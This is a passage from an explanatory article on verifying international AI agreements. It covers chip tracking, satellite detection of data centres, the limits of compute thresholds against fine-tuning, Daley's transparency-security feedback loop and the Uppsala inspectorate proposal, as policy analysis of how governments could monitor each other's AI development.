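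Daley, an AI specialist at Western University in Canada, thinks both governments might want this if neither expected a small lead to last. A government that thought a lead would be permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Chips that nobody has declared

According to Baker and colleagues, a monitoring system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the easiest claim to fake. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the search for hidden data centres will fail first.

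The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total.

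Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look increasingly ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | Unusual for a building of this size |
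| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to tell apart from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive sign |

The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single project, whose software searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but none of this accounts for people trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

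Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for buildings, especially since developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. New chips should be easier to track than chemicals, for which the CWC has to cover thousands of plants. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential manufacturing machines. But tracking new chips does not find those already sold.

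### What a compute threshold misses

The amount of an ingredient needed to make a tonne of mustard gas is set by chemistry and doesn't change. Any fixed limit on computing power, however, becomes less effective as training methods improve, because developers can train more capable AI with the same computing power.

The agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept together outside monitored sites. At the rate assumed above, 16 such chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If better methods made training ten times more efficient, the same chips could achieve the same result in six months. Even without that improvement, they could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days, unmonitored.

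Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would deal with this by also restricting some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including methods for finding covert projects. But an idea for a better algorithm can fit in a notebook, so inspectors would have to pry into people's work far more than chemical inspectors do. Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring cannot keep a capability out of reach forever, but see it as a way to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before others catch up.

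A model can also become more capable without new training. Daley points out that reasoning models can do more when they have more computing power while answering. A limit on training would not affect this. One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips so that they can answer users but cannot efficiently train a large model together, but this would not affect it either. Monitoring how people use a model would require knowing where every copy is, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights.

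Fine-tuning is the hardest case for a treaty on AI behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this comes to roughly 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 GPU could do in about nine hours.

The same amount of text would require more computing power for a larger model, but not enough to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations. Even if all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's parameters took part in every step, the job would take about 5 × 10^21 operations, half that threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also propose a separate, higher limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models.

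Lowering the thresholds far enough to catch such jobs would also cover universities, small companies and some hobbyists. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their system, partly to avoid that kind of intrusion. Compute monitoring could therefore give warning that someone was building a powerful new model, but would be unlikely to detect someone changing the behaviour of an existing one.

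### Daley's feedback loop

Even for large training runs, governments would have to agree on how much monitoring was enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

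Daley thinks that AI could make this kind of dispute worse through a feedback loop:

1. A government fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it limits the data it provides.
2. The other government becomes less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the original fear.

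Better analysis can speed up the loop by extracting more from the same data. A series of attestations might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing power is. Governments also have to consider what a rival could learn from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

Coe and Vaynman had already described the conflict between transparency and security. Daley adds that a technical improvement in monitoring can make agreement harder. This is plausible, but Daley supports it with historical examples and reasoning, not measurements. Such improvements can also make agreement easier. The OPCW's restricted software, for example, made chemical analysis more acceptable by showing inspectors only the answer they needed.

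Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls "filterability". Evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Achieving this would weaken Vaynman and Volpe's prediction that AI arms control will fail. But Daley says it is conjecture that filterability could be achieved for large-scale computing against a determined government.

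Fingerprints and sealed logs do fairly well against this standard, because the owner can see exactly what leaves the building. Recomputation would meet it only if both sides trusted the cluster that did the work. Power readings do badly, because the same curve that shows a hidden training run also shows how the data centre normally operates. No filter can stop a rival from combining the official data with satellite images and job advertisements.

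Daley also wants governments to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and AI would need much shorter cycles. Monitoring would have to work during training, with a fast procedure for challenges and consequences agreed in advance. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can report it but it is too late to stop it. Even during training, there is time to respond to a run that lasts months but not to a nine-hour fine-tuning job.

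### The Uppsala proposal

Continuous monitoring is also central to a proposal that Andersson Sundén and colleagues published through Uppsala University in June 2026. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to see who carried out inspections and how.

In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international institution carried out the inspections in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for two-country treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. All ten clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means from interference came from two-country treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment.

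From this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a broad AI treaty would need its own inspectorate. It would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and receive further data volunteered by companies. Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites and investigate anomalies. A treaty member could also request a visit, and suspicious data could trigger one automatically.

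The historical data give this only limited support. The numbers are small, since the percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms in the larger treaties and 3 of 61 in the two-country ones, and several mechanisms may come from the same treaty. The data also don't measure whether the mechanisms negotiators chose actually worked. A stronger argument for continuous monitoring is that periodic visits are almost useless against software that the owner can restore in an hour.

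Automatic triggers are the most useful part of the proposal. If an unusual reading started an inspection, no government would have to accuse another by requesting a challenge inspection, and a suspect's powerful ally could not block the inspection by persuading other governments not to request one.

The difficulty is false alarms. If the inspectorate monitored 1,000 data centres and each had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm in any month, it would have to make about 120 unnecessary visits a year. That is more than half the number of industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly indicate that a data centre was training an AI model, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. Making the triggers less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the inspectorate would miss more violations.

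The triggers would also depend on the data coming in. A government that wanted to cheat would not volunteer data from a secret site, and its electricity company might not report honestly either. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would use about as much power as a large commercial building, so it might never trigger an inspection.
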